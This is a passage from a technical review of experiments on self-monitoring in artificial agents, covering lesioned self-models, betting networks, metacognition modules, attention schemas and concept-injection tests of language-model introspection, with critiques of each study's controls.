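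The AUROC shows that the intact agents ranked their answers well, but it doesn't measure whether their confidence was too high overall. The opt-out rate suggests that their confidence in wrong answers was often still above 0.5. If they were wrong about 11.5% of the time here too, but opted out of only 4.4% of bets, they must have bet on at least six in ten of their mistakes.

### What the wiring decided in advance

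Phua's wiring guaranteed the contrast between accuracy and confidence, so the contrast isn't a discovery about self-knowledge. In this experiment, the network that chooses actions takes input from the workspace and never from the self-model, so silencing the self-model could not reduce accuracy. The confidence output received only zeros, so it had to give the same number every time. A constant confidence value always gives a type-2 AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is what all 20 agents scored.

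Phua chose this arrangement to separate the two abilities cleanly. The result confirms that the lesion worked, but it can't show that an agent needs a self-model to judge its own answers.

The confidence output produced the figure of 0.54 from a row of zeros, an input it had not been trained to handle. The figure is close to the confidence of someone guessing, but this is weak evidence that the agents resemble people with blindsight, who believe they are guessing. If Phua had retrained the confidence output with no information as input, it would have learned to give the agents' average accuracy, about 0.88. An agent with a confidence of 0.54 would also bet on every answer, because 0.54 is above the betting threshold.

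Language-model researchers often replace a component's output with its average instead of zeros. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) explains that this is less likely to create activity that never occurs in normal operation. In Phua's agents, using the average would have changed the value of the constant confidence output but not the AUROC. Phua also replaced the self-model's numbers with random noise and, in a separate test, shuffled them. Both reduced the AUROC to about 0.50. These controls show that confidence depends on the vector's contents, not just on the presence of activity. They don't answer the objection about wiring, because in each case the confidence output loses its only source of information.

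The result with the workspace silenced has a different problem. The network that chooses actions also loses its input, so its right answers are lucky guesses, which a monitor can't identify without extra information. The self-model still received the core's 64 numbers, but either they contained nothing useful about the cue or the self-model had not learned to use them without the workspace.

The confidence signal also had no influence on what the agent did on the grid. *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (2026) describes testing for such influence by nudging a monitor's output and measuring whether the agent's choice of action changes. In Phua's first experiment, nudging the signal could not have changed the agent's choice.

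A lesion is more informative when the experimenter did not build the pathway and doesn't know where it runs. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes lesions of this kind in language models. The experimenters replace the activity at one position in the text, such as the line break after an answer, with an average from other trials, and measure whether the model's stated confidence changes. They might find that the position doesn't matter, a result that was never possible for Phua's self-model. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) applies the same method to error detection. Both papers caution that averaging the activity for high and low confidence does not produce the activity for medium confidence, so the lesion removes information without putting the model into a neutral state.

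### Whether a plain confidence output would do as well

Phua's paper lacks the decisive comparison between the self-model and a plain confidence output trained on the same signal. That output could take the workspace as its input or, for a stricter comparison, all 89 of the self-model's inputs. The agents without a self-model had an AUROC of about 0.50, but Phua had not trained them to produce confidence and so does not treat their scores as independent evidence for the self-model.

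There are good reasons to expect a plain output to do well. Seven of the self-model's inputs are the scores from which the agent chooses its action, and these already contain a confidence signal that can be obtained without adding a monitor. If the two leading actions score 2.0 and 0.5 and the rest are negligible, the usual conversion into probabilities gives the top action a probability of 0.82. If they score 1.1 and 1.0, it gives 0.52. According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), careful evaluations have found that more elaborate scores rarely beat such simple ones at detecting a classifier's mistakes.

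In *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax*, Cacioli (2026) tested a more elaborate score in networks that classify photographs. Each layer in these networks predicts the activity of the layer below. The network's energy is the sum of the prediction errors and a term for how well the output matches a given label. Cacioli fixed each possible label in turn as the answer, let the network settle and measured its energy. The confidence score was the gap in energy between the best label and the runner-up. Because this score draws on every layer, it might be expected to contain more information than the output probabilities alone.

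In all six conditions, however, its type-2 AUROC was lower than that of the ordinary output probabilities. In the first condition, the shortfall ranged from 0.066 to 0.155 as training went on. Cacioli explains this by showing that the energy gap is roughly

$$\text{energy gap} \;\approx\; \text{ordinary confidence margin} + R,$$

where $R$ is a remainder that comes from the other layers. Training never ties $R$ to whether the answer is right, so it mostly adds noise. The evidence comes from one small network design, one random seed and 1,280 test images. Phua's self-model did learn from right and wrong answers, so it need not have this fault. Still, Cacioli's result shows that reading more of a network doesn't by itself improve self-assessment.

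Two of Phua's controls come closer to the missing comparison. After training, the self-model's 64 numbers varied along only about two independent dimensions. Phua compared them with a summary of similar size from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that keeps the directions in which data vary most. The self-model predicted correctness better than the PCA summary did, by 5.1 percentage points of AUROC. That lead is modest, and PCA doesn't use information about which answers were right or wrong. A plain trained output would have learned from that information.

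The other control is a linear probe, which predicts correctness from a weighted sum of the workspace's numbers. Phua describes its result for one agent, whose AUROC was about 0.5 even with the self-model intact. Phua found that the contents of this agent's slots barely differed between right and wrong answers, so they held little information about correctness. The probe still did better than the self-model, recovering some information that the self-model had lost. Phua concludes that the self-model amplifies a strong signal about correctness and destroys a weak one.

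If that is right, it is a serious flaw in a monitor, because a faint sign of trouble may be the only warning. This single agent shows that an elaborate monitor can be worse than a simple probe of the same workspace, but not how a probe would compare with the self-model in the other 19 agents. Similarly, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes on a language model's internal activity separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence did. The probes' AUROC was 0.09 to 0.15 higher on recall and logical reasoning.

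### Giving a monitor more information

*Audited calibration under regime shift as a computational test of support-structured broadcast* (Walsh, 2026) avoided one weakness of such comparisons by keeping every version's decisions identical. A simulated system uses two noisy readings to decide which of two possible states the world is in. On 30% of trials, one reading becomes much noisier, but the system still treats it as reliable and gives it about eight times the weight it should.

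The system turns the total strength of its evidence, $L$, into a probability with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\alpha L})$, where a smaller $\alpha$ keeps $p$ closer to 0.5. One version uses the same $\alpha$ on every trial. Another, which Walsh calls the auditor, uses one $\alpha$ for good conditions and a different one for bad. In bad conditions, both versions were right 68.1% of the time before any further evidence. The average gap between stated probability and actual frequency was 12.9 percentage points for the version with a single $\alpha$ and 0.8 for the auditor.

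However, Walsh also gave the auditor a flag identifying the current conditions, which the other version lacked, and attributes the improvement to that flag. Apart from the flag, the auditor is the same plain formula fitted twice. The result supports the idea that a monitor needs evidence about how reliable its inputs are, but gives no reason to prefer an elaborate monitor once it has that evidence. Walsh proposes a harder test in which the auditor has to infer the conditions itself.

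Better calibration also did not improve the overall result in this simulation. Each version could take a second pair of readings, for a deduction from its score, when its confidence was below 0.8. The auditor did so more often in bad conditions, where it helped, and scored better there. Over all trials, though, its average score after deductions was 0.695, slightly below the other version's 0.702.

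### Taking away slots

Phua's second experiment used agents with a workspace but no self-model. In an empty room, the agent sees two cues, a colour and a type of object. It has to remember both while it moves around, then report each one when prompted. This is the closest Phua's agents come to reporting on the content of a state, although a correct report is also just a correct answer to the task. The cues can reach the rest of the agent only through the workspace.

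| Slots | Both reports right | Accuracy over all steps | Sharpness of ignition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.5% | 90.7% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 28.1% | 44.8% | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.0% | 12.7% | 0 |

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile with others in the paper. An agent that gets both reports right in 99.5% of episodes should be right on almost every report, but Phua puts accuracy during the reporting period at 89.2%. The two measures presumably count different steps. Phua also gives the difference between four slots and two as 9.70 standard deviations in one place and 1.65 in another. Both would be large effects, but only the larger figure fits the averages and their spread.

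The collapse with no slots results from how the agents were wired, as in the first experiment. Agents built without a workspace scored only about 15% or 16% over all steps because the cues never reached them. The ignition figures are also weak evidence of anything like ignition in the brain. Phua measured how steeply the workspace's total activity rose, and writing into an empty slot raises that activity whether or not anything competed for the slot.

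The result with two slots is more interesting, because two slots might have been enough for two cues. But Phua cut the slots to two in agents that had learned to use four, and agents trained with two might have performed well. The closest comparable lesion study from 2026, by He and Wu, shows how much removing parts after training can matter. With the workspace off, the answering module in their small language models still has its own facts. The best possible guesses from those facts would be right 46% to 53% of the time on questions that need both modules, but the trained models were right only 21% to 27% of the time.

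In related models, He and Wu found much the same loss when they replaced the messages with average ones or with messages from other stories, so the loss did not depend on using zeros. They also trained models in which the answering module could read all the facts without the workspace. Silencing the workspace still lowered those models' scores by 75 percentage points. A trained system can therefore depend heavily on a component it could have done without, so even a large loss after a lesion doesn't show that the architecture was necessary.

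Another of Phua's measurements suggests that the two-slot agents had a problem besides lost information. Phua trained a linear decoder to identify a stimulus from the agents' internal activity during the delay. In five agents, it did so almost perfectly at every capacity from one slot to four, and failed only with no slots. So with two slots, the decoder could still find information about the stimulus, even though the agents seldom got both reports right. The comparison isn't exact, because the decoder had to identify only one of two possibilities, while the agents had to report two cues. But it suggests that a workspace can hold information in a form that the part producing reports has not learned to use.

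Phua also showed the agents a series of distractors after a cue. With four slots, a trace of the cue remained after four distractors, but with two slots it was gone by the second distractor. Phua compares this to experiments in which one image prevents people from seeing another shown just before it. In the agents, the rule for writing to the slots explains most of the effect. New material fills the empty slots and then replaces the contents of the first slot, so the number of slots largely determines how long the cue lasts. A workspace with gating could keep an important cue and block distractors.

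### Noise in the workspace

In the third experiment, Phua added random noise to the slots after the agent had written to them and before it read them. The numbers in the slots had a standard deviation of 1. Agents with a workspace and no self-model were about 100% accurate without noise, but fell to 75% when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.04. At 0.10, their accuracy was close to chance. Two standard remedies, including training the agents with noise in the workspace, made no real difference. Agents with a self-model were still more than 80% accurate with noise of 0.50.

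Phua calls the first result "broadcast amplification" because a workspace sends its noise, along with its information, to everything that reads it. If an error in the workspace reaches both the part that acts and the part that produces self-reports, the report will agree with the action, and comparing the two will not reveal the error.

The controls give only weak support to Phua's further conclusion that a self-model provides quality control over what the workspace broadcasts. When Phua switched off the self-model and let the action network read the slots directly, the agents were still robust. A self-model that was switched off can't have filtered out the noise. These agents also broadcast in the same way as the fragile ones, so broadcasting alone can't explain the fragility. Something about how the robust agents were built or trained must have led them to store the cues more robustly.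 The training signal for confidence is one candidate, but Phua does not isolate its effect.

The fragile agents may have stored the cues only faintly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a straight boundary separates two possible answers, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 pushes a stored cue across it a quarter of the time. The cue must then lie about 0.67 × 0.04 = 0.027 from the boundary, which is tiny compared with the normal variation in the slots. Agents that stored the two answers further apart could tolerate more noise without a monitor.

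Compression doesn't explain the difference either. In a pilot with five agents of each design, those with an ordinary compressing layer in place of the self-model fell to 75% accuracy at a noise level of 0.023. The self-model agents in the pilot were less consistently robust than the main result suggests. Three of the five stayed above 75% at every noise level tested, but the other two fell to 75% at a noise level of about 0.17.

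Agents that tolerated noise did not necessarily cope with new conditions. Across all the designs, agents that scored higher on Phua's markers, including type-2 AUROC, tended to lose more accuracy when the test conditions differed from training. Phua adapted another marker from a test that researchers use to assess consciousness in people, which measures how complex the brain's response to a pulse is. Agents with a workspace were expected to score higher on this marker, but they scored 0.33, compared with 0.78 and 0.84 for simpler agents. Measures developed for brains may therefore be a poor guide to what an artificial workspace does.

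Gating, which Phua's workspace lacked, is another possible defence against noise. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues found that their selector gave less weight to more corrupted inputs, with a correlation of −0.64 for simple shapes and −0.29 for film posters and plot summaries. For the shapes, they trained only 4,544 parameters, compared with 92,578 and 113,340 for two competing methods. But they corrupted the inputs before the workspace received them, whereas Phua added noise to what was already inside, which a gate at the entrance can't remove.

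Phua measured how noise affected the agents' accuracy but not how it affected their confidence, which matters more for self-assessment. An agent that fell to 75% accuracy and lowered its confidence to match would be a more reliable judge of its own answers than one that remained 80% accurate but gave every answer a confidence of 0.95.

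## Adding a monitor or a model of attention to agents

Comparing agents trained with and without a monitor shows more directly than a lesion whether the monitor was worth adding. Researchers have made such comparisons for networks that bet on their own answers, agents that predict their own future states and agents that model their own attention. Most of these studies measured how well the agents did a task, not how accurately they described themselves, so the results are only indirect evidence about self-reports.

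### Networks that bet on another network's answers

*Consciousness and metarepresentation* (Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali, 2007) describes an early monitor of this kind, built to overcome a limitation of ordinary neural networks. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to complete statements about an English family and an Italian one, such as who was whose wife. Some of its internal units came to respond to a person's nationality, although the input didn't specify it. But the network could use this information only to complete more statements of the same kind. Cleeremans and colleagues added a separate network that takes such internal activity as its input and learns to use it for a different task.

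In a simulation by Cleeremans and colleagues, a digit network learned to recognise the numerals on a digital watch. A betting network took the 100 units in the digit network's middle layer as input and learned to bet high when the digit network was right and low when it was wrong.

Early in training, the digit network was usually wrong and the betting network mostly bet low. Later, the digit network was usually right and the betting network mostly bet high. Betting this way scores well without requiring the network to tell right answers from wrong ones. After about 40 rounds of training, when the digit network was right half the time, always betting the same way no longer scored well, and the bets were no better than chance. The simulation shows that one network can track another's overall accuracy, but gives little evidence that it can pick out individual mistakes.

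A companion simulation came closer to a report on content, because its observing network learned to reconstruct all 35 units of a small digit network from the 5 units in that network's middle layer. For part of the training, the observing network's error had fallen by a larger proportion than the digit network's.

*Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010) uses betting networks to model experiments in which people, including a patient with blindsight, bet on their own answers. The main network learned to reproduce patterns that represented stimuli in different positions. Fixed connections calculated the differences between the pattern it received and the one it produced, and the betting network bet according to a weighted sum of those differences.

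To imitate blindsight, Pasquali and colleagues made the patterns noisier. They chose not to disconnect the betting network because that "would obviously result in a dissociation" between answering and betting. The lesion that Phua later used has this weakness. The table shows averages for 15 networks. Its last three rows are calculated from the counts of right and wrong answers that Pasquali and colleagues give for each kind of bet.

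| | Clear patterns | Noisy patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80% | 78.5% |
| Good bets | 66% | 48.5% |
| High bets after right answers | 63% | 37% |
| High bets after wrong answers | 23% | 9% |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.70 | 0.64 |

On noisy patterns, the networks were four times as likely to bet high after a right answer as after a wrong one. Pasquali and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the networks bet at chance on these patterns, because only about half of their bets were good. That share was low because the networks had started to bet low more often, and a low bet on a right answer counts as a bad bet. Type-2 AUROC, which ignores any overall tendency to bet low, fell only from 0.70 to 0.64. With clear patterns, 66% of the networks' bets were good, and the bets partly tracked whether the answers were right. A network that bet high every time would have made good bets 80% of the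 time without tracking this at all.

In another simulation, they tested whether a betting network could transfer its skill to a new task. They trained it on random patterns, froze it, and then had the main network learn strings of letters that followed hidden rules. After a short period of learning, the main network was right 72% of the time. The betting network bet high on 51% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, a modest AUROC of 0.60. Since it had learned to bet on different material, it must have picked up some general sign of error.

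These results don't favour an elaborate monitor. A weighted sum of differences is very close to a plain confidence output, the baseline that a more complex monitor would have to outperform.

A newer system, MAPS, which appears in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), combines a betting network with a "cascade", in which activity builds up over several steps. Its designers switched the two parts on and off separately. On a version of the blindsight task, with 450 random starting points, the combination did significantly better than a system with neither, but most of the gain came from the cascade. In the game Harvest, adding the betting network raised the average reward from 18.9 to 20.6, a small gain given how much the results varied, while a rival method scored 32.8.

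### Three monitors in a predator-prey world

Ying Xie's *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (April 2026) used much better controls. Its agents live on a loop-shaped strip with five food sources and two predators. At each step, an agent moves left, moves right or stays still. It gains 1 point for eating, loses 5 if a predator catches it, and loses points while inside a danger zone that sweeps around the strip. In a harder version, the predators alternate between fast and slow phases, 30% of the food is poisonous but looks like the rest, and the agent's view is noisy.

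Each agent has three recurrent layers, which change at fast, medium and slow speeds, and a workspace through which they exchange information every ten steps. Xie added three modules:

- **Metacognition** reads all three layers and produces a confidence value, an uncertainty value and a weight for each layer in the workspace. It also predicts the layers' next states, and its prediction error serves as a "surprise" signal.
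- **The self-model** predicts what the three layers will contain five steps later.
- **Subjective duration** estimates how much is happening, and adjusts how much the agent values future rewards compared with immediate ones.

In the add-on design, the modules' outputs returned to the agent as extra inputs, which it could learn to use or ignore. Xie trained two of the modules with auxiliary losses, which are extra errors that training reduces alongside the main one. The total was

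$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{surprise}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{self-pred}} .$$

The policy term favours actions that lead to reward, and the entropy term encourages the agent to explore by varying its actions. The next term is the error in predicting what the agent will observe. The last two are the metacognition module's error in predicting the layers' next states and the self-model's error in predicting the layers' states five steps later.

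Xie trained every design from 20 random starting points and measured how much food an agent ate per death. One control had no modules but larger layers, which gave it about as many parameters as the agents with modules. Another kept the modules but trained them to predict random targets.

| Design | Food per death, standard world | Food per death, harder world |
|---|---|---|
| Modules as add-ons | 1.34 | 0.90 |
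| Modules wired into decisions | 1.56 | 1.08 |
| No modules | 1.38 | 1.03 |
| No modules, larger layers | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| Modules trained on random targets | 1.21 | 0.98 |

These are averages for training runs of 50,000 steps. The add-on modules gave no significant benefit in either world, and runs of 10,000 steps had the same result. Xie could conclude little from a two-dimensional version of the game, because none of the agents learned to play it well.

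The modules' outputs barely changed from one moment to the next. In one typical agent, confidence stayed at about 0.47 whatever was happening, and its standard deviation was below 0.006 in all 20 agents. The weights for the layers did not shift even when the agent died. When Xie shifted the confidence value by 0.5, the agent's choice of actions hardly changed, so the agent had learned to ignore that value. Xie's explanation is that the modules compute their outputs from the agent's own layers, so they give the agent a delayed and less complete form of information it already has.

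### Wiring the modules into decisions

Xie then changed the design so that the agent could not ignore the modules. The strength of the entropy term became $0.01 \times (1.5 - c)$, where $c$ is the agent's confidence, so a less confident agent explored more. The workspace broadcast only when surprise passed a threshold, instead of every ten steps. The self-model's prediction went directly into the network that chose actions.

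In the harder world, agents with this wiring did better than those with add-on modules by 0.62 standard deviations. This result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06, where the threshold is 0.05). Their advantage over agents with no modules was only 0.15 standard deviations, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.67). However, 20 runs are too few to rule out a real difference that small. An 80% chance of detecting one would require roughly 700 independent runs of each design.

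The wiring may mostly have undone harm that the add-on modules caused. Agents with add-on modules did worse than agents with none (0.90 against 1.03), though this difference was not significant either. Perhaps the auxiliary losses made the shared layers less useful for the main task. When Xie wired in one module's signal at a time, agents scored 1.04 with the self-model's predictions, 0.96 with confidence and 0.94 with surprise.

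Even the self-model's contribution is doubtful. Feeding its predictions to the network that chooses actions doubled that network's input, which added about a thousand parameters. The control with larger layers and no modules had the highest average in the harder world. Xie acknowledges that replacing the self-model's predictions with random numbers would have been a useful control, since it would show whether the content of the predictions mattered.

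### What Xie's confidence signal was for

Training never compared Xie's confidence value with whether the agent had chosen well. The surprise error trained the part of the metacognition module that predicts the next state, which is separate from the part that produces confidence. In the add-on design, training could shape confidence only through whatever slight effect confidence had on the agent's behaviour. In the wired design, confidence controlled exploration, but training still had no error term for being confident and wrong.

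The module wasn't trained to assess the agent's performance, so its constant confidence of 0.47 doesn't show that it can't learn to. Xie also measured survival, not calibration or type-2 AUROC. The null result is good evidence that attaching these modules doesn't help an agent survive in this world, but it is almost no evidence about whether a monitor trained on right and wrong answers would judge them well. To test that here, an experimenter would first have to decide what counts as correct. For example, confidence could be the agent's estimate of its chance of avoiding the predators for the next 50 steps. The experimenter could then train the metacognition module and a plain confidence output on that outcome and compare them.

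Xie recommends putting self-monitoring on the pathway that leads to decisions. This may be good advice for performance, but it doesn't directly apply to self-reports. An accurate confidence signal can inform reports without affecting the agent's actions, provided the part that produces reports has access to it. If the signal is uninformative, using it in decisions doesn't fix that.

The parts of the modules that had something to predict did learn. Their errors in predicting the agent's future states fell during training, and the self-model correctly rated the slow layer as more predictable than the fast one. That rating is true of every agent with this design at every moment, so it is not a report on the agent's present state.

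### Showing an agent where its attention is

Attention schema theory holds that the brain controls attention using a simplified model of it. This suggests adding a different component to agents, a model of their own attention. A designer can supply this model directly, by showing the agent the current state of its attention, or can train part of a network to predict that state.

Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, gave an agent a ready-made model of its own attention, called an attention schema. The agent plays a game of catch on a grid of 10 by 10 pixels. A ball falls from top to bottom in ten steps, changing direction on the way, and the agent has to meet it with a paddle. Each pixel has a 50% chance of turning black at every step, which makes the ball very hard to see. The agent's attention is a "spotlight" of 3 by 3 pixels, which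 it controls and inside which there is no noise. The attention schema is a separate grid that shows the spotlight's position and nothing about the ball.

The agent gained half a point for every step on which the ball was in the spotlight and lost half a point otherwise. After 150,000 training games, five agents with the schema averaged about 3.5 points out of 5, so they kept the ball in the spotlight for about 8.5 of the 10 steps. Agents trained without the schema averaged about 0.4 points, or 5.4 steps. Agents with the schema also caught about 70% of the balls. Their scores fell sharply when Wilterson and Graziano blanked the schema after training.

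Wilterson and Graziano argue that the agents without a schema still had the information they needed, because the spotlight appears as a clear patch in a noisy picture. They accept that a larger network or much more training might have enabled the agents to find it. This evidence suggests that an explicit display makes the information much easier to use but may not be essential.

A more basic limitation for self-reports is that the agent did not have to form an accurate picture of its own attention, because the experimenters' software drew the schema and it was always correct. Wilterson and Graziano also say that the agent can't report verbally. They suggest that its information, if put into words, might describe a movable thing, distinct from the ball and the paddle, that has to cover the ball for the agent to earn rewards.

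### A schema that works without being accurate

Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, adapted the game to test whether an agent would develop an attention schema on its own. They kept the extra grid, but its black square no longer followed the spotlight automatically. The square started each game at the spotlight's position, and the agent could then move it freely. The table gives their results with 50% noise. The share of balls caught is calculated from the catch score, which was +2 for a catch and −2 for a miss.

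| Condition | Tracking score (maximum 4) | Balls caught |
|---|---|---|
| Agent controls the square | 3.74 | 93% |
| Square always follows the spotlight | 3.73 | 94% |
| Square moves at random after training | 0.93 | 49% |
| Extra grid removed after training | −0.82 | 28% |
| Agent trained without the extra grid | −0.39 | 29% |

The agent had learned to use the square in a way that worked as well as an exact display of its attention, although the square did not show its attention exactly. Piefke and colleagues trained a separate network to work out the spotlight's position, out of 64 possibilities, from the square alone. It was right 61% of the time. With a randomly moving square it was still right 40% of the time, presumably because the square and the spotlight start together and both move down one row at each step. Accuracy was 60% with the noisy picture alone and 81% with the picture and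 the square together. Piefke and colleagues conclude that the agent needs only hints about where its attention is, which it can combine with what it sees.

An agent that reported its attention from this schema alone would therefore be wrong about 40% of the time, even though it controlled its attention almost perfectly. To report more accurately, it would also have to use the picture.

How much the schema helped also depended on the amount of noise. When every pixel outside the spotlight was black, the spotlight stood out and the agent hardly needed the square. The agent depended on the square most at 50% noise, when the spotlight was hard to find in the picture. Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent for each noise level, so the exact pattern is uncertain, but it makes sense that a self-model would help most when a system can't easily work out its own state from other information.

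The same game could test a self-report. An experimenter could train an extra output to report the spotlight's position, then move the spotlight without giving the agent any signal and see whether the report changed to match.

### Predicting and controlling attention

Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, trained networks to model their own attention. The networks use the same kind of attention scores as language models. A small recurrent network, the schema, reads the result of applying these scores and does two things. It predicts what the attention mechanism will finally pass on, and it produces a mask, a list of ones and zeros that leaves some scores alone and switches others off. If $m$ is the attention mechanism's final output and $\hat{m}$ is the schema's prediction of it, then

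$$\text{prediction error} = (\hat{m} - m)^2, \qquad \text{new scores} = \text{old scores} \circ \text{mask},$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. With scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a mask of 1, 0 and 1, for example, the middle part of the input no longer has any influence.

Liu and colleagues compared this design with four others. One had attention but no recurrent network. The other three had the same recurrent network, but placed it before, after or alongside the attention mechanism. This comparison is a good control because it separates the effect of modelling attention from the effect of having a recurrent network at all. The agents played cooperative games in which they had to avoid wandering ghosts or clean a maze together.

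The agents with an attention schema earned the highest rewards in the ghost game over ten random starting points, including in surroundings that differed from those in training. The results in the maze were similar. Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantages marginal. They also tried variants of the schema. The full design did best, along with a variant in which the network that chose actions received the schema's prediction of attention instead of attention itself.

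In these agents, the schema's prediction is the closest thing to a report on attention. But Liu and colleagues judged the agents by their rewards, and high rewards don't show that the predictions were accurate.

### Reading another network's attention

*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) tests whether the same kind of schema has a social benefit. A network that learns to predict its own attention might become better at judging the attention of others, or its own attention might become easier for others to judge.

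Farrell and colleagues trained networks to tell objects apart in photographs, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. In networks with a schema, training gave 95% of the weight to classifying the pictures and 5% to predicting the network's own attention. The researchers then recorded the attention of some of these networks, the "senders", and made a scrambled copy of each record. Other networks, the "receivers", learned to tell the real records from the scrambled ones. Only the final part of each receiver changed during this training. The table shows how often the receivers were right, averaged over 27 tests in each case. Guessing would give 50%.

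| | Receiver has a schema | Receiver has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender has a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender has no schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Most of the benefit came from giving the sender a schema, which raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when the receiver had none and by 26 when the receiver had one. Giving the receiver a schema added 10 points when the sender also had one, and about 2 when it did not.

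Farrell and colleagues also checked whether the schema had simply made the networks more capable. Networks with a schema were no better than networks without one at classifying the photographs or at learning to classify new pairs of objects, so the benefit was specific to attention.

However, the sender's advantage may not come from self-prediction. For networks with a schema, Farrell and colleagues recorded the attention scores after the mask had switched some of them off. Those records contain more zeros, which could make a real record easier to distinguish from a scrambled one whether or not the sender had learned to predict itself. The right comparison would be with networks that have a mask but no self-prediction.

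In a further experiment, two networks coloured the same picture, each choosing pixels at every turn without seeing the other's choice. They shared a reward that grew with each newly coloured pixel and shrank when their choices overlapped. The average reward was 2.04 when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. In mixed teams, the network without a schema coloured more and more pixels as training went on, while its partner coloured few. Farrell and colleagues think the schema had made the partner easier to predict. But a partner that colours only a few pixels is also easy to avoid, even if its choices are hard to predict.

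A receiver in these experiments is an outside observer, so its accuracy measures how readable the sender is to others, not how well the sender can describe itself. Farrell and colleagues could have compared the two by giving some networks their own attention records to judge. If a network judged its own records better than equally trained receivers did, that would be some evidence of privileged access. If it did no better, the schema would still help outside observers understand the network.

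*Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) builds an attention schema into transformers and describes benefits in efficiency and robustness. Together, the attention schema experiments give reasonable evidence that a schema helps a system control its attention, and weaker evidence that it makes that attention readable to others. None of them tested whether an agent's reports about its own attention were accurate.

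### How self-prediction makes networks simpler

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, offer a possible reason why a network that predicts itself would be easier to read. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small photographs or film reviews, and at the same time to predict some of their own internal activations. If $a$ stands for the $n$ activations and $\hat{a}$ for the network's predictions of them, the training error was

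$$\mathcal{L} = w_c\,\mathcal{L}_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\,(\hat{a} - a)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the classification error and the weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ set the importance of each task. Training can change $a$ as well as $\hat{a}$. A network can therefore reduce its error by predicting its activations better, or by making them easier to predict.

Premakumar and colleagues found signs of the latter. They removed the self-prediction outputs after training, so the networks they compared had identical structures. Networks that had learned to predict themselves had a narrower spread of weights in the final layer. They also had a lower real log canonical threshold, which is roughly the number of parameters a network effectively uses. A higher $w_s$ generally made the networks simpler still.

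Classification accuracy mostly stayed the same. It rose slightly for film reviews but fell sharply in the smallest digit-recognition networks when self-prediction had a weight of 20 or 50.

Premakumar and colleagues compared these networks only with ones that had no extra task. Some other prediction task might have simplified them just as much, which could be tested with a control like Xie's random targets. The self-prediction task was also easier than it sounds. In the digit and film-review networks, the final layer had to predict the hidden layer that fed into it, so it could in principle have succeeded by copying its input, without the network forming any compressed model of itself.

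A low prediction error is also a poor measure of self-knowledge. Suppose a network predicts 8 for an activation of 10, which gives a squared error of 4. If training shrinks the activation to 1 and the prediction to 0.8, the squared error falls to 0.04, although the prediction is still 20% too low. A network whose activations never changed could even predict them perfectly, but its accurate reports about them would be useless because they would be the same for every input.

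Simpler activity could make self-reports more reliable if training removes only irrelevant detail, but less reliable if it also removes small differences that distinguish a secure answer from a doubtful one. Premakumar and colleagues measured their networks' accuracy, but not whether the networks' internal activity still indicated when they were wrong.

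## How well language models report on themselves without an added module

Unlike the small agents with monitors or attention schemas, language models can describe themselves in words, and some of what they report is accurate, although nobody built either into them. A new architecture therefore has to do better than an ordinary language model, and how hard that is depends on the kind of report.

Most recent research is about reports on content. *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes how researchers who have studied introspection in people and animals for more than a century are now studying it in language models. It introduces the subject with concept injection, a test that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised in 2025. A month after the article, Shiller reviewed a year of injection experiments in *LLM Introspection* (2026), repeated them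 on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy".

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

To inject the concept of bread, Lindsey first needs the activation pattern that represents it. He gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer just before it replies. He then subtracts the average activations for the same prompt with other words. In a new conversation, he explains that researchers can inject thoughts into the model, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. As the model reads the question and replies, his software adds the bread pattern to its activations $h$ at the chosen layer:

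$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other words}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}} .$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. The model reads the same text with or without an injection, so it can't get the answer from that text. To count as a success, the reply has to be coherent, report an injected thought and name the right concept. The model also has to report the thought before it uses the word for the concept, so that it can't be reacting to its own text.

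Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, on 50 concepts. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the most favourable injection layer and strength. None of the nine gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, but some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms.

The 20% figure depends heavily on the layer and strength of the injection. Injection worked best in a layer about two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.1. When it was too weak, the model usually reported no injected thought. When it was too strong, the concept dominated the response, and injecting "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". An injected concept could also affect the response without being reported. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model reported no injected thought, then added, "The ocean remains calm and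 undisturbed."

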